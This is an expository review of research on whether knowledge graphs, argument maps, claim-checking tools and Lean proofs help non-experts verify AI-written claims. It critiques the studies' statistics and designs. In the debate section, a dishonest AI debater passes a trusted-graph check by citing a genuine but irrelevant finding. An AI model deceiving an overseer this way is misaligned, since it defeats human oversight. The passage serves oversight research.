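The nodes in a knowledge graph are things, and the links are the relations between them. An argument map instead uses whole statements as nodes, with links showing which statements support or oppose others. The table shows both ways of representing the objection that a patient with bladder cancer should not have cisplatin because her kidneys are weak and the drug can harm weak kidneys.

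| | From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | cisplatin | can harm | weak kidneys |
| | the patient | has | weak kidneys |
| Argument map | "Cisplatin can harm weak kidneys" and "Her kidneys are weak" | together support | "She should not have cisplatin" |
| | "Her last kidney test was normal" | opposes | "Her kidneys are weak" |
| | "The test is two years old" | weakens | the link in the row above |

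Each row of the knowledge graph is a claim triple, with a subject, a predicate and an object. A program can look up a triple in a database, so knowledge graphs are useful to someone who lacks facts. But the graph leaves out the reason for combining the two facts. The argument map includes that reason, along with the kidney test and the doubt about the test's age. No database has an entry for "She should not have cisplatin", so a person still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

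### Checking a quantum claim without quantum training

In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) used claim triples to check a result in quantum computing, although nobody on their team had expertise in the field. They designed the system for intelligence analysts, who often have to assess unfamiliar technology.

In May 2025, researchers at the company Kipu Quantum reported a "runtime quantum advantage". Their algorithm, running on a 156-qubit IBM processor, had solved certain optimisation problems faster than two conventional programs. Du and colleagues later asked an AI agent whether the advantage was real, gave it instructions for six layers of checks, and left it to work alone.

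The agent first collected 11 sources, including Kipu's paper, four others by mostly the same authors and three rebuttals. In the second layer, it extracted 20 claim triples from the paper, such as (the algorithm, runs on, IBM's processor). It graded each by the kind of evidence behind it, from physical measurements down to unsupported assertion.

This layer also makes measurements comparable, and in doing so the agent found a problem that a lay reader can follow. Kipu's reported runtimes of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds left out about 2 seconds for translating each problem into instructions for the processor. The conventional runtimes left out about 1.65 seconds of preparation. Du and colleagues conclude that including the quantum overhead would roughly double the runtime and largely eliminate the speedup.

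That conclusion needs checking too. Two extra seconds nearly double a 2.2-second run, but they make a 0.2-second run eleven times as long. Kipu reported a speedup of at least 3.5 times over one of the conventional programs. If the speedup was exactly 3.5 times for both runs, adding the missing time to both sides nearly eliminates the advantage on the short run, reducing it to 1.1 times, but the quantum method is still 2.2 times as fast on the long run. An analyst who read only the summary would wrongly think that the overhead alone settles the question.

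The third layer compares each triple with the paper's own evidence. Of the 20 triples, six were fully supported, eight were partially supported, three were overclaims and three were neutral or merely descriptive. One overclaim was an expected advantage of "several orders of magnitude", for which the paper gave no analysis. The agent also found that an advertised 80-fold speedup was a single extreme case. The typical speedup was five- to sevenfold, and the conventional program in that comparison had used only one processor thread.

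Next, the agent compared the paper with the other sources. Its four companion papers added little independent support, like agreement among toxicologists who have all read the same report. Both outside teams that had directly tested the algorithm disputed its claimed advantage. One team, at the rival company D-Wave, replaced the quantum step with a simple conventional one and got solutions of similar quality. By March 2026, Kipu's own researchers had acknowledged that conventional programs could match or beat their method.

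The fifth layer covers information from outside the scientific literature. All six authors worked for Kipu, which was selling the algorithm, and the agent found no declaration of competing interests. IBM supplied the processor, owned one of the conventional programs and offered Kipu's product on its own platform.

Finally, the agent listed competing explanations with the evidence for each. It concluded that the algorithm had run on quantum hardware, but that the advantage probably came from how Kipu had measured it. To estimate confidence, the system repeats its analysis and compares answers from several AI models. The models gave the same answer about the hardware but different answers about the advantage, which was what the analysts had asked about.

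### Does one case show that the method is reliable?

Du and colleagues write that a system like theirs "can reliably evaluate" new technologies, but one case can't show that, because even a tool that is right half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that a tool is right at least nine times in ten, researchers would need to see it get 29 cases right in a row.

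The case also favoured the agent, which could look up much of the answer because specialists had already published rebuttals. Analysts with a search engine and an ordinary chatbot might have found the same rebuttals, but the study had no comparison group. It also included no breakthrough that turned out to be genuine, so a tool that rejected every claimed breakthrough would have passed. Du and colleagues don't report that any specialist checked the 20 verdicts.

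A better test would use many claims, including some that later held up, and give the system only what was available on the day each claim appeared. Under that limit, the agent could still have found the single processor thread and the extreme case, which are the best evidence for the method, because both were in Kipu's own paper, but not D-Wave's experiment, which came four months later.

### Scoring a whole paper

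*Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) reduces a paper to a single score. A language model picks out up to 16 statements from the paper and gives each a role, such as hypothesis, method, evidence, result or conclusion. It then connects the statements with arrows that run from the hypothesis towards the conclusion and never form a loop, a structure called a directed acyclic graph.

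AI agents search the web and rate each statement from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including the credibility of its sources and the strength of its evidence. The software uses these ratings to give every arrow a confidence score from 0 to 1, and then measures six features of the graph. The table shows the default weights of these features, with invented values for one paper.

| Feature | What it measures | Weight | Example |
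|---|---|---|---|
| B, bridge coverage | Share of statements on a route from hypothesis to conclusion | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| P, best path | Average confidence of the arrows on the strongest route | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| R, redundancy | Number of separate routes (at most three), divided by three | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| F, fragility | Doubt about the arrows that hold the routes together | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| H, coherence | Share of arrows between roles that usually go together, such as evidence and result | 0.10 | 0.90 |
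| K, coverage | Share of three key roles (evidence, method and result) on the routes | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is

0.15 + 0.25B + 0.25P + 0.15R − 0.15F + 0.10H + 0.10K,

which comes to 0.82 for this paper. The added 0.15 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

An arrow's confidence depends on the roles of the two statements, their ratings and the words they share. The calculation doesn't test whether one statement follows from the other, so two well-sourced statements can get a strong arrow even if they have little to do with each other. In a single chain of a given length, fragility depends only on the strongest arrow, so raising the weakest arrow to the same strength doesn't change the chain's fragility.

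Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues also want distrust of a statement to lower confidence in whatever depends on it. With the default settings, the step that does this lowers an arrow's confidence by at most 8%, even if the software assigns no trust at all to the statement behind it. They kept the effect small so that scores wouldn't collapse while ratings were still coming in.

The team compared the scores with rough labels of "good", "neutral" or "bad" for 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology. After they tuned the weights, a good paper outscored a bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tuned and tested the system on the same papers, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They also didn't compare it with any other method, such as asking a model to rate each paper directly. They present it as an aid that reviewers can inspect, not as a definitive measure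 of a paper's quality.

### How errors add up

Suppose an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to be sound, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A reader who sees a green tick beside every step, each deserving 95% confidence on its own, may not realise that the whole argument deserves less. For the whole argument to deserve 95%, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely to be sound.

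Plato's Cave would give this argument 0.95 for its best path. It uses a geometric mean, which cancels out the effect of length, to avoid favouring short paths. But a longer argument is usually riskier. With only two steps of the same quality, the chance that both are sound would be 90%.

The 60% figure holds if every step is necessary and errors are unrelated. If the steps tend to fail together, the chance that all ten are sound could be as high as 95%. Adding a second, independent ten-step argument for the same conclusion raises the chance that at least one argument is sound throughout from 60% to 84%.

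Real error rates can be in this range. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), one of the researchers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples to be true, and a colleague who rated 100 of them judged 90% true. They rated only 1% to 2% false and the rest plausible or implausible. If a ten-step argument consisted of independent triples like these, all ten would be true 57% of the time at the higher rate and 35% at the lower one.

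### Matching statements to a source

Other tools check each statement against a text or an existing graph. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says paracetamol is safe in recommended doses but can harm the liver in large ones, and a claim that paracetamol is safe in any amount. The document yields the triple (paracetamol, is safe in, recommended doses) and the claim yields (paracetamol, is safe in, any amount), so the difference is easy to see.

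In the actual system, a neural network turns both graphs into numbers and passes them, along with the original text, to a language model that gives the verdict, so nobody has to read the triples. Across seven sets of claims, this raised the average accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 65.3% to 71.1%, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. Giving Llama the triples as text raised it only to 66.4%.

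Most of the gain therefore came from a version of the graph that a person can't read. Some of the gain may have come from training, since Chen and colleagues trained the neural network on fact-checking examples but didn't train Llama. The result is promising for automated checking, but it doesn't show that the triples would help a non-expert.

*TripleCheck*, by González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) at the drug company Novo Nordisk, is meant for people to read. It splits an AI system's medical answer into triples and checks each one against the documents the AI retrieved for its answer and against a large knowledge graph drawn from papers, patents and clinical trials. If only the graph supports a triple, the statement may well be true but lack a proper citation. If neither source supports it, the AI may have made it up.

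For example, SciFact, a standard set of test claims, includes the statement that vitamin B12 deficiency raises levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. SciFact labels the statement unsupported because the accompanying text doesn't back it up, but the knowledge graph contains plenty of support for it. A non-expert would then know to look for a better source rather than conclude that the claim is false.

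TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two language models that compared claims with text directly, without a graph, scored 0.74 and 0.79. The graph's advantage, if it has one, is that it shows people where support is missing. González and colleagues have so far tested this with only one user, a biomedical researcher who reviewed 30 examples and found the breakdown helpful. When only the graph supported a claim, this researcher tended to assume that the claim was true and the citation was missing. That assumption is reasonable only if the graph is right, which is uncertain because software extracted its contents automatically.

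### What gets lost on the way into a graph?

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding errors like these. The system answers questions about food and health using FoodAtlas, a knowledge graph that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Users see a summary of the evidence before they see an answer. They can then trace a path from a food to a chemical to a disease, and open the sentence that a link in the path is based on.

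One food scientist doubted a link indicating that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source sentence described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries, and the extraction software had apparently recorded the treatment as an ingredient.

The same scientist wondered why a question about heart disease had returned so few foods. The system had matched "heart disease" to the narrower condition "pulmonary heart disease", and choosing the broader term brought in more evidence. The graph may have been correct, but the system had searched the wrong part of it.

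Graphs can also leave out important details. Participants complained that the links gave no doses or concentrations, so they couldn't judge whether a food would have any effect. In a GraphCheck example, a news report described the cancellation of a Saturday exam after evidence of cheating. A small language model omitted both the day and the reason from its graph, and the system rejected a true claim about the cancellation. Chen and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure the quality of an extracted graph, so a user may have no warning that something is missing.

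A tool can extract a claim perfectly and still fail to verify it because the reference graph is incomplete. The graph may not yet include a recent discovery or a rare disease, so a true statement about either will look unsupported. A non-expert who assumes that anything missing from the graph is false will reject the newest findings most often.

The scientist caught the blueberry error because they already had reason to doubt it. A non-expert might never open the source sentence. Lee and colleagues also point out that the system doesn't indicate when relevant information is missing from both the retrieved evidence and the user's own knowledge. The cisplatin answer that leaves out kidneys has the same problem, and drawing an answer as a graph doesn't solve it.

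Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that VArify improves verification or reduces over-reliance. Only six people with food-science experience used the finished system, and none used another system for comparison. In an earlier study with a plain chat window and tables, five students tended to read the answer first and then look for entries that matched it. One relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe". VArify shows the evidence first to discourage this, but that order confused one of the six later participants, and two sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick to see the answer.

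### Right verdicts, different reasons

Even when an AI model's verdict on a claim is right, the graph of its reasoning may not match a specialist's. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, studied 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real study. They graphed how experts and AI models reasoned from the claim, through the study's methods and findings, to the error, such as generalising from too little evidence.

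With the full study and detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected about 75% of the claims, but its reasoning matched an expert's on only 32%. Of the 158 separate lines of reasoning in its explanations, 19% matched an expert's, and the researchers accepted another 63% as valid alternatives. They rejected the remaining 18%, either because the study didn't support the reasoning or because the reasoning didn't justify the verdict.

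An overseer can't check a model's graph just by comparing it with an expert's, because most of the differences are harmless. Ghafoor and colleagues note that telling a valid alternative from a faulty one often takes expertise. To sort them, they relied partly on AI judges, including the models they were testing, and partly on one author who knew which model had produced each explanation.

The verdicts are also weak evidence that the models understood the studies. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5 rejected more of the claims without a study to read (85%) than with one.

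### Requiring evidence for every claim

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes using argument maps to control what enters an official record. Engineers already use similar maps in safety cases, where Goal Structuring Notation links each safety claim to arguments and evidence. In Moghaddam's design, a language model drafts the map and a separate program with fixed rules accepts or rejects it.

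The map contains claims, evidence, rules, assumptions, steps of inference and notes on uncertainty. To pass, it must link every claim to evidence or label it as an assumption for a person to approve. The evidence must come from an authorised source, and the map must include every required step and show any conflicts. The record must also identify the model, instructions and source material behind each AI-written part, along with any human edits. If a draft fails, the program reports which rule it broke, and the model or a person revises it.

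The rule about required steps could help with omissions. If every chemotherapy recommendation had to include a statement about kidney function, an answer that never mentioned kidneys would fail. The overseer wouldn't have to know that kidneys matter, but a specialist would have to write the rule beforehand, so it couldn't cover a danger that nobody had thought of.

The program can confirm that evidence is present, but not that it supports the claim. For example, the map could pass even if the claim "this reactor valve will hold" were linked to an authorised test report for a different valve. Moghaddam accepts that linking a claim to a source doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct. The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment, so it is unclear how often people would approve doubtful assumptions just to get a draft through.

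### Checking a debate against a trusted graph

A research proposal called *Knowledge Graphs and Ologs* would add a knowledge graph to debate. An olog, or ontology log, is a record of the things and relations that someone's statements commit them to. Software would turn each debater's statements into triples and compare them with a trusted graph. People would check only the statements that the graph could neither support nor refute. The system would also keep each model's commitments between training sessions, so that a contradiction with a statement from months earlier would show up.

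This could be useful for settled facts. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, the judge could have used a trusted graph to confirm at once that Concorde carried passengers. However, the proposal has no results yet, and it treats mismatches too simply. It assumes that a statement missing from the graph is either new knowledge or a lie or mistake, and the judge most needs help telling these apart. A statement may also seem to be missing because the software misread it or the graph is incomplete. In a debate about new research, the judge could easily mistake an honest debater for the liar.

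A dishonest debater could also pass the check with a genuine but irrelevant finding, for example that a solvent harmed rats at a thousand times the dose found in a factory. The triple (solvent, harms, rats) would match the trusted graph, but it leaves out the dose.

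## Do graphs make people more accurate at finding errors?

A graph is useful to an overseer only if it helps her find errors she would have missed in ordinary prose. The developers of AutoVerifier and VArify did not measure this, but other teams have compared people's judgements with and without graphs. Their results are hard to interpret because graph-based tools usually do more than draw a diagram. They also split the argument into small steps, and many add colours and buttons that might help just as much without the diagram.

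### Judging an argument one step at a time

An early experiment split arguments into steps without drawing them as graphs. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge a claim about a text they hadn't read if each person looked at only one step of the argument.

One of the organisation's staff read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The staff member then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree. The main claim was at the top, with subclaims supporting it and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second reader added rebuttals, also quotations, to undermine particular steps.

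Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming every subclaim was. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

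Judges who saw a claim without any argument guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims. With the full trees, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. A simpler version, with quotations directly under the main claim and no subclaims, was right 65% of the time, which is too close to 69% to show that the subclaims helped.

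Even 69% is a favorable figure, because the researchers chose the pass mark and the way of combining estimates after seeing the results. With another setting they report, accuracy was 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in these rules changed many verdicts.

The requirement that every step must pass also makes it hard for true claims to get through. The full trees had about four steps each. If judges pass a sound step 80% of the time, and their errors on different steps are independent, a true claim with four steps gets through only

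0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of the time, which is about the share that did.

Under a more lenient setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the argument, but the film's artistic treatment of history was what excited the reviewer. The person writing rebuttals couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument lacked. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the form of claims, as argument maps do.

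### Is it the graph or the buttons?

Ought's judges never saw a whole tree, so the experiment doesn't show whether a diagram helps. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram on 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student checked ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a unit conversion mistake. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

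The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. One was plain text. The other three presented the same solution interactively, as highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a graph whose nodes held the numbers and whose links showed the operations connecting them. All three put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

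| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students using the graph were 12 points more accurate than those reading plain text, and students using interactive text were seven points more accurate. The graph's five-point advantage over interactive text could easily be chance, because accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. Students did significantly better with all three than with plain text, so the colours, summary and buttons helped, and the graph may have improved accuracy further.

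A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups, so a format that only made students more suspicious would have appeared to improve accuracy. Each student also saw just one sound solution, so the study provides little evidence about under-reliance. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to include all nine types of error without tiring the students.

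The students' success at identifying the faulty step is better evidence, because suspicion alone isn't enough to know which step is wrong. Success was 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text, and 13 points higher with interactive text. The exact significance levels need checking, though, because the paper reports the same test result for accuracy, error location and response time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three.

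These students could also have solved the problems themselves. The researchers rightly point out that checking is a different task from solving, but someone who can work out that the bathroom measures 5 feet by 10 can check the answer in a way that a non-expert overseer can't.

### The same reasons as text and as a graph

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, came closer to isolating the effect of the graph. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write an argument map for each answer to a puzzle, and showed people the same reasons either as text, with headings and bullet points, or as a graph. The graph's nodes contained short phrases that expanded into full sentences on hover. Colours and line styles distinguished support from objection, and users could open or close branches. The graph group therefore still had more interactive features than the text group.

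The 204 participants, recruited online, worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In one verbal puzzle, they saw a list of what someone was doing at certain times and had to work out when that person could have gone to the park. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one missing. Participants answered each of 15 questions, read the AI's reasons and answered again. For five questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer. Participants saw no separate recommendation, because earlier research had found that people think more carefully without one.

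The table shows how the graph group's results differed from the text group's. The first and third measures are rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, though Wang and colleagues call them over-trust and under-trust.

| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 points fewer | no significant difference |
| Wrong answers replaced with the right one | 13 points more | 23 points fewer |
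| Right answers rejected | no significant difference | 19 points more |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

On verbal puzzles, the benefit came entirely from the hard questions, where people with graphs accepted wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often and corrected them 18 points more often. This is one of the larger reductions in over-reliance achieved by any display, and no red marks or second AI pointed out the errors.

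It would not necessarily make an overseer more accurate. Four of the ten hard questions came with reasons for a wrong answer, so accepting 19.9 points fewer of those should have raised the share of good decisions by about 8 points (0.4 × 19.9). The actual rise was 5.7 points, and it was not quite statistically significant. The difference implies that people with graphs also rejected about 3.8 points more of the right answers. If both effects stayed the same with a different AI that is right with probability p, the graph would improve total accuracy only when

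19.9(1 − p) > 3.8p,

which means only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time.

That threshold is very rough, because the 3.8 points come from a difference too small to measure well. But another result supports the same conclusion. Having a graph reduced over-reliance more among participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, but it also increased their under-reliance more. People who read a graph closely may find real errors but also reject sound arguments.

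### Why did the graph hurt on visual puzzles?

Wang and colleagues think a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. A verbal puzzle consists of statements and inferences, so people can check each node's statement against the puzzle and follow the links to see what depends on it. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture. To check a node that describes how the shapes change from one panel to the next, people have to turn the words back into shapes while remembering where the node fits in the argument.

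Participants' comments support this. People given visual puzzles asked for highlighting on the images, including 12 of the 44 commenters in the text group. When the researchers checked the graphs earlier, they also found nodes describing visual details too subtle for anyone to confirm reliably from the image. Graphs made people less accurate even on easy visual puzzles, so difficulty doesn't explain the reversal.

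The researchers also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding. On visual puzzles, people spent 28 seconds per question with graphs and 37 with text, yet rated the graphs as more helpful and engaging. But a false sense of understanding should mainly lead people to accept wrong answers, and they did not accept significantly more of those with graphs, though they rejected many more right answers. They may have been unable to connect the graph to the picture and ended up closer to guessing. Drawing the same reasons directly on the images would test the first explanation, but nobody in this study had that option.

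In both kinds of puzzle, people were less accurate with the format that got higher satisfaction ratings. Each participant saw only one format, so this doesn't show that anyone offered both would have chosen the worse one. In Zhou's experiment, however, the students who used the graph were both the most accurate and the most satisfied. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor basis for choosing an aid, because satisfaction doesn't reliably track accuracy.

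Other comparisons of graphs with text also have mixed results. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard found in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) that people understood a recommendation system better from a text explanation than from a graph. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that a visual tool called ReasonDiag helped people find faulty steps in an AI model's reasoning, but the tool also uses automatic logic and fact checks, which may account for some of the benefit. In *ReTrace* (2025), people did better on almost all the evaluation questions with visualised reasoning than with raw text, and found the work easier.

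### More caution, same edits

Unlike puzzles, which have one right answer, many technical reports need a reader to decide which sentences to change. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers and the other defended one of them against criticism. The participants were scientists and engineers, but the study excluded anyone who already knew the papers well.

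Participants could ask an AI system about the papers while editing. PaperTrail splits the AI's answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them, so users can see which of the AI's claims the papers support and which of the papers' claims the AI left out. Each participant edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary display that linked sentences to source passages.

The list of omitted claims is unusual and promising because it can show someone who doesn't know the field what an answer should have mentioned. It works only if the missing point is in the papers the system has processed. If those papers never discuss kidneys, PaperTrail couldn't show that an answer about cisplatin should have mentioned kidneys.

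With PaperTrail, participants' average trust in the AI fell significantly, from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't rely on it less, since they edited the drafts no more than they did with the ordinary display. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the similarity between the original and final wording averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary display. Participants' confidence in their edits did not change significantly either.

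Time pressure was probably part of the reason. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, the software was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. One said the pressure made them depend on the AI more. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary display, and one found it too cluttered for a laptop screen.

However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking, since correcting the one false number in a draft may do more good than rewriting half of it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edits, so PaperTrail may have led people to make better edits but not more of them, or it may have had no effect. Some of its warnings may also have been false alarms, as can happen with any tool that extracts claims automatically.

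### Tools that people have only rated

Some evaluations only collect people's opinions. In *Computational Fact-Checking of Online Discourse*, Wittenborg, Stocker and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns a news article about climate change into claim triples and compares them with a knowledge graph. The graph contains the headline statements of the latest major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The tool colours statements in the article by how well they match the graph.

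The team interviewed ten experts and surveyed 43 members of the public, who generally thought such a tool was needed and approved of this one. But the experts specialised in knowledge graphs, not in climate science, and nobody tested whether the tool helped readers tell true statements from false ones more accurately. The researchers found only direct matches reliable enough to score. They expect people who distrust scientists to reject a graph built from scientists' statements, which is close to Levy's worry about people who trust the wrong institutions.

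*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that checks whether the works a paper cites support what the paper says about them. Like a graph, it links each claim to its evidence. A reviewer can click on a sentence, read the tool's verdict and open the cited work at the relevant passage.

Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool and gave it a median rating of 6 out of 7 for usefulness. Most would not accept a "supported" verdict without checking it, and they were even more inclined to recheck a "not supported" verdict. Their caution seems right, because the tool sometimes based a "not supported" verdict on only the free opening pages of a paywalled paper.

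In a separate test on eight manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched those of a single human annotator 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool was too cautious and called a supported claim only partly supported. The 71% figure does not show how accurately people find errors when they use the tool.

Ten of the 11 reviewers tried the tool on one manuscript in their own field and one outside it. Mocan and colleagues asked only what the reviewers thought of the tool, so it isn't known whether it helped them catch more unsupported claims, including in the manuscript outside their field.

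### Has anyone tested lay people on specialist claims?

The table compares these studies by how closely they resemble a non-expert overseer's task. A study has an expertise gap if its participants lacked the training needed to judge the content.

| Study | Participants | Task | Expertise gap | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | At least four judges per step, 2,722 judgements in all | Judge steps in arguments about film reviews | No, only a hidden text | Accuracy |
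| Zhou and colleagues | 125 undergraduates | Find planted errors in school mathematics | No | Accuracy, error location, time |
| Wang and colleagues | 204 people recruited online | Solve puzzles with AI-written reasons | No | Over-reliance, under-reliance, corrections, ratings |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 NASA researchers | Edit AI-written drafts about unfamiliar papers | Partial | Trust, amount of editing, confidence |
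| Wittenborg and colleagues | 10 graph experts, 43 survey respondents | Comment on a climate fact-checking tool | Not tested | Opinions |
| Mocan and colleagues | 11 peer reviewers | Try a citation checker | Partial, for ten reviewers | Opinions |

The studies with a partial gap between participants' expertise and the material they checked did not measure accuracy, so the accuracy results come only from studies with no real gap. A literature search found no controlled experiment in which lay people used graphs to check expert-level claims, although one may exist.

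The nearest result comes from Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*. They taught lay people to build Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose nodes are uncertain facts and whose arrows show how one fact affects the probability of another. In their example, there is a 40% chance of traffic, which causes a delay 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of rain, which causes one 60% of the time. If the two are independent and nothing else causes delays, the chance of a delay is

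1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.9)(1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 67%.

Finding a way to avoid the traffic cuts it to 48%. The user draws the graph and enters the probabilities, and the software does the arithmetic.

Over two days, 59 people worked on three problems like those intelligence analysts face. One involved pieces of evidence that depended on each other, like the verdicts of toxicologists who have all read the same report. People with the software earned 48% of the marks on the explicit questions, compared with 20% for people who had general training in probability and a blank document.

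This is a large difference, but the software group had 3.5 hours of training and the others had 1.5. The software also calculated the answers, so the benefit may have had little to do with seeing a diagram. Most importantly, the problems supplied the facts that people needed. A lay juror could use such a network to combine two toxicologists' findings correctly, but she would first need to learn from another source how reliable each finding is.

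*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) later tested a fuller version of the same software on 256 people. Teams using it did far better than individuals with ordinary office software, but the teams also had report templates and their members could learn from one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much the graphs contributed. Practice in drawing arguments as graphs may also help. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) found that students who spent a 12-week seminar mapping philosophical arguments improved substantially on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Such a course would teach a regulator to follow an argument about a reactor valve, but not to judge whether the metal can withstand the heat.

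The gains on verbal puzzles may not carry over to technical claims. In those puzzles, people had all the facts they needed, and their wrong answers often came from drawing a bad inference from correct facts. In a specialist argument, the inference may be fine and the error may be in a statement that only an expert would question.

FindTheFlaws contains sound and flawed solutions to specialist questions. Researchers could test whether graphs make people more accurate by showing these solutions to lay people as plain text, interactive text or a graph. Half the solutions should be sound, so that someone who rejects everything scores only 50%. The flaws should include false premises and omissions, because a graph that helps people spot bad inferences may not help them spot these.

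## What does a machine-checked proof let a non-expert confirm?

Someone reading a diagram still has to decide whether each step of an argument is sound, but a computer can check the steps if the whole argument is written in a formal language. Programs called proof checkers, of which Lean is one of the best known, do this for mathematics and software. Checking a finished proof takes far less ability than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a very capable AI system. A proof checker examines every step, unlike debate, which narrows a dispute to one step for a judge to examine.

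### How Lean checks a proof

A user gives Lean a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from a definition, an earlier step or an axiom (a statement mathematicians accept without proof), and rejects the proof if any step fails. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes the process as translating a proof down to the "bare-bones axioms of mathematics".

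Addition makes a simple example. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n

n + next(m) = next(n + m)

These are enough to prove that two and two make four:

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

A Lean proof can cover infinitely many numbers, for example by showing that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The definition of addition gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement holds for 0. The definition also gives 0 + next(n) = next(0 + n), where next(n) is the number after n. If 0 + n = n, the right side equals next(n), so the statement holds for the next number too. It therefore holds for every natural number. Someone who can't follow this argument can still run Lean, see that it accepts the proof, and conclude that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms.

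The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Sounding convincing can help a model persuade a human judge, but it has no effect on whether the checker's kernel accepts a proof.

Even mathematicians sometimes use Lean to check arguments they don't fully understand. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, even though they didn't fully understand it.

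### What is left to trust

Lean's acceptance of a proof shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. Anyone who relies on the plain-language version of the claim must also trust the items in this table.

| What has to be right | How it could go wrong | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | A bug lets a false proof through | Have someone run the proof through a second checker |
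| The axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove | Ask for the list of axioms and compare it with Lean's three standard ones |
| The definitions | A familiar word or symbol has an unusual meaning | Ask whether they come from a library that experts have reviewed |
| The match with the claim in words | The formal statement says something weaker or different | Ask someone who can read both |

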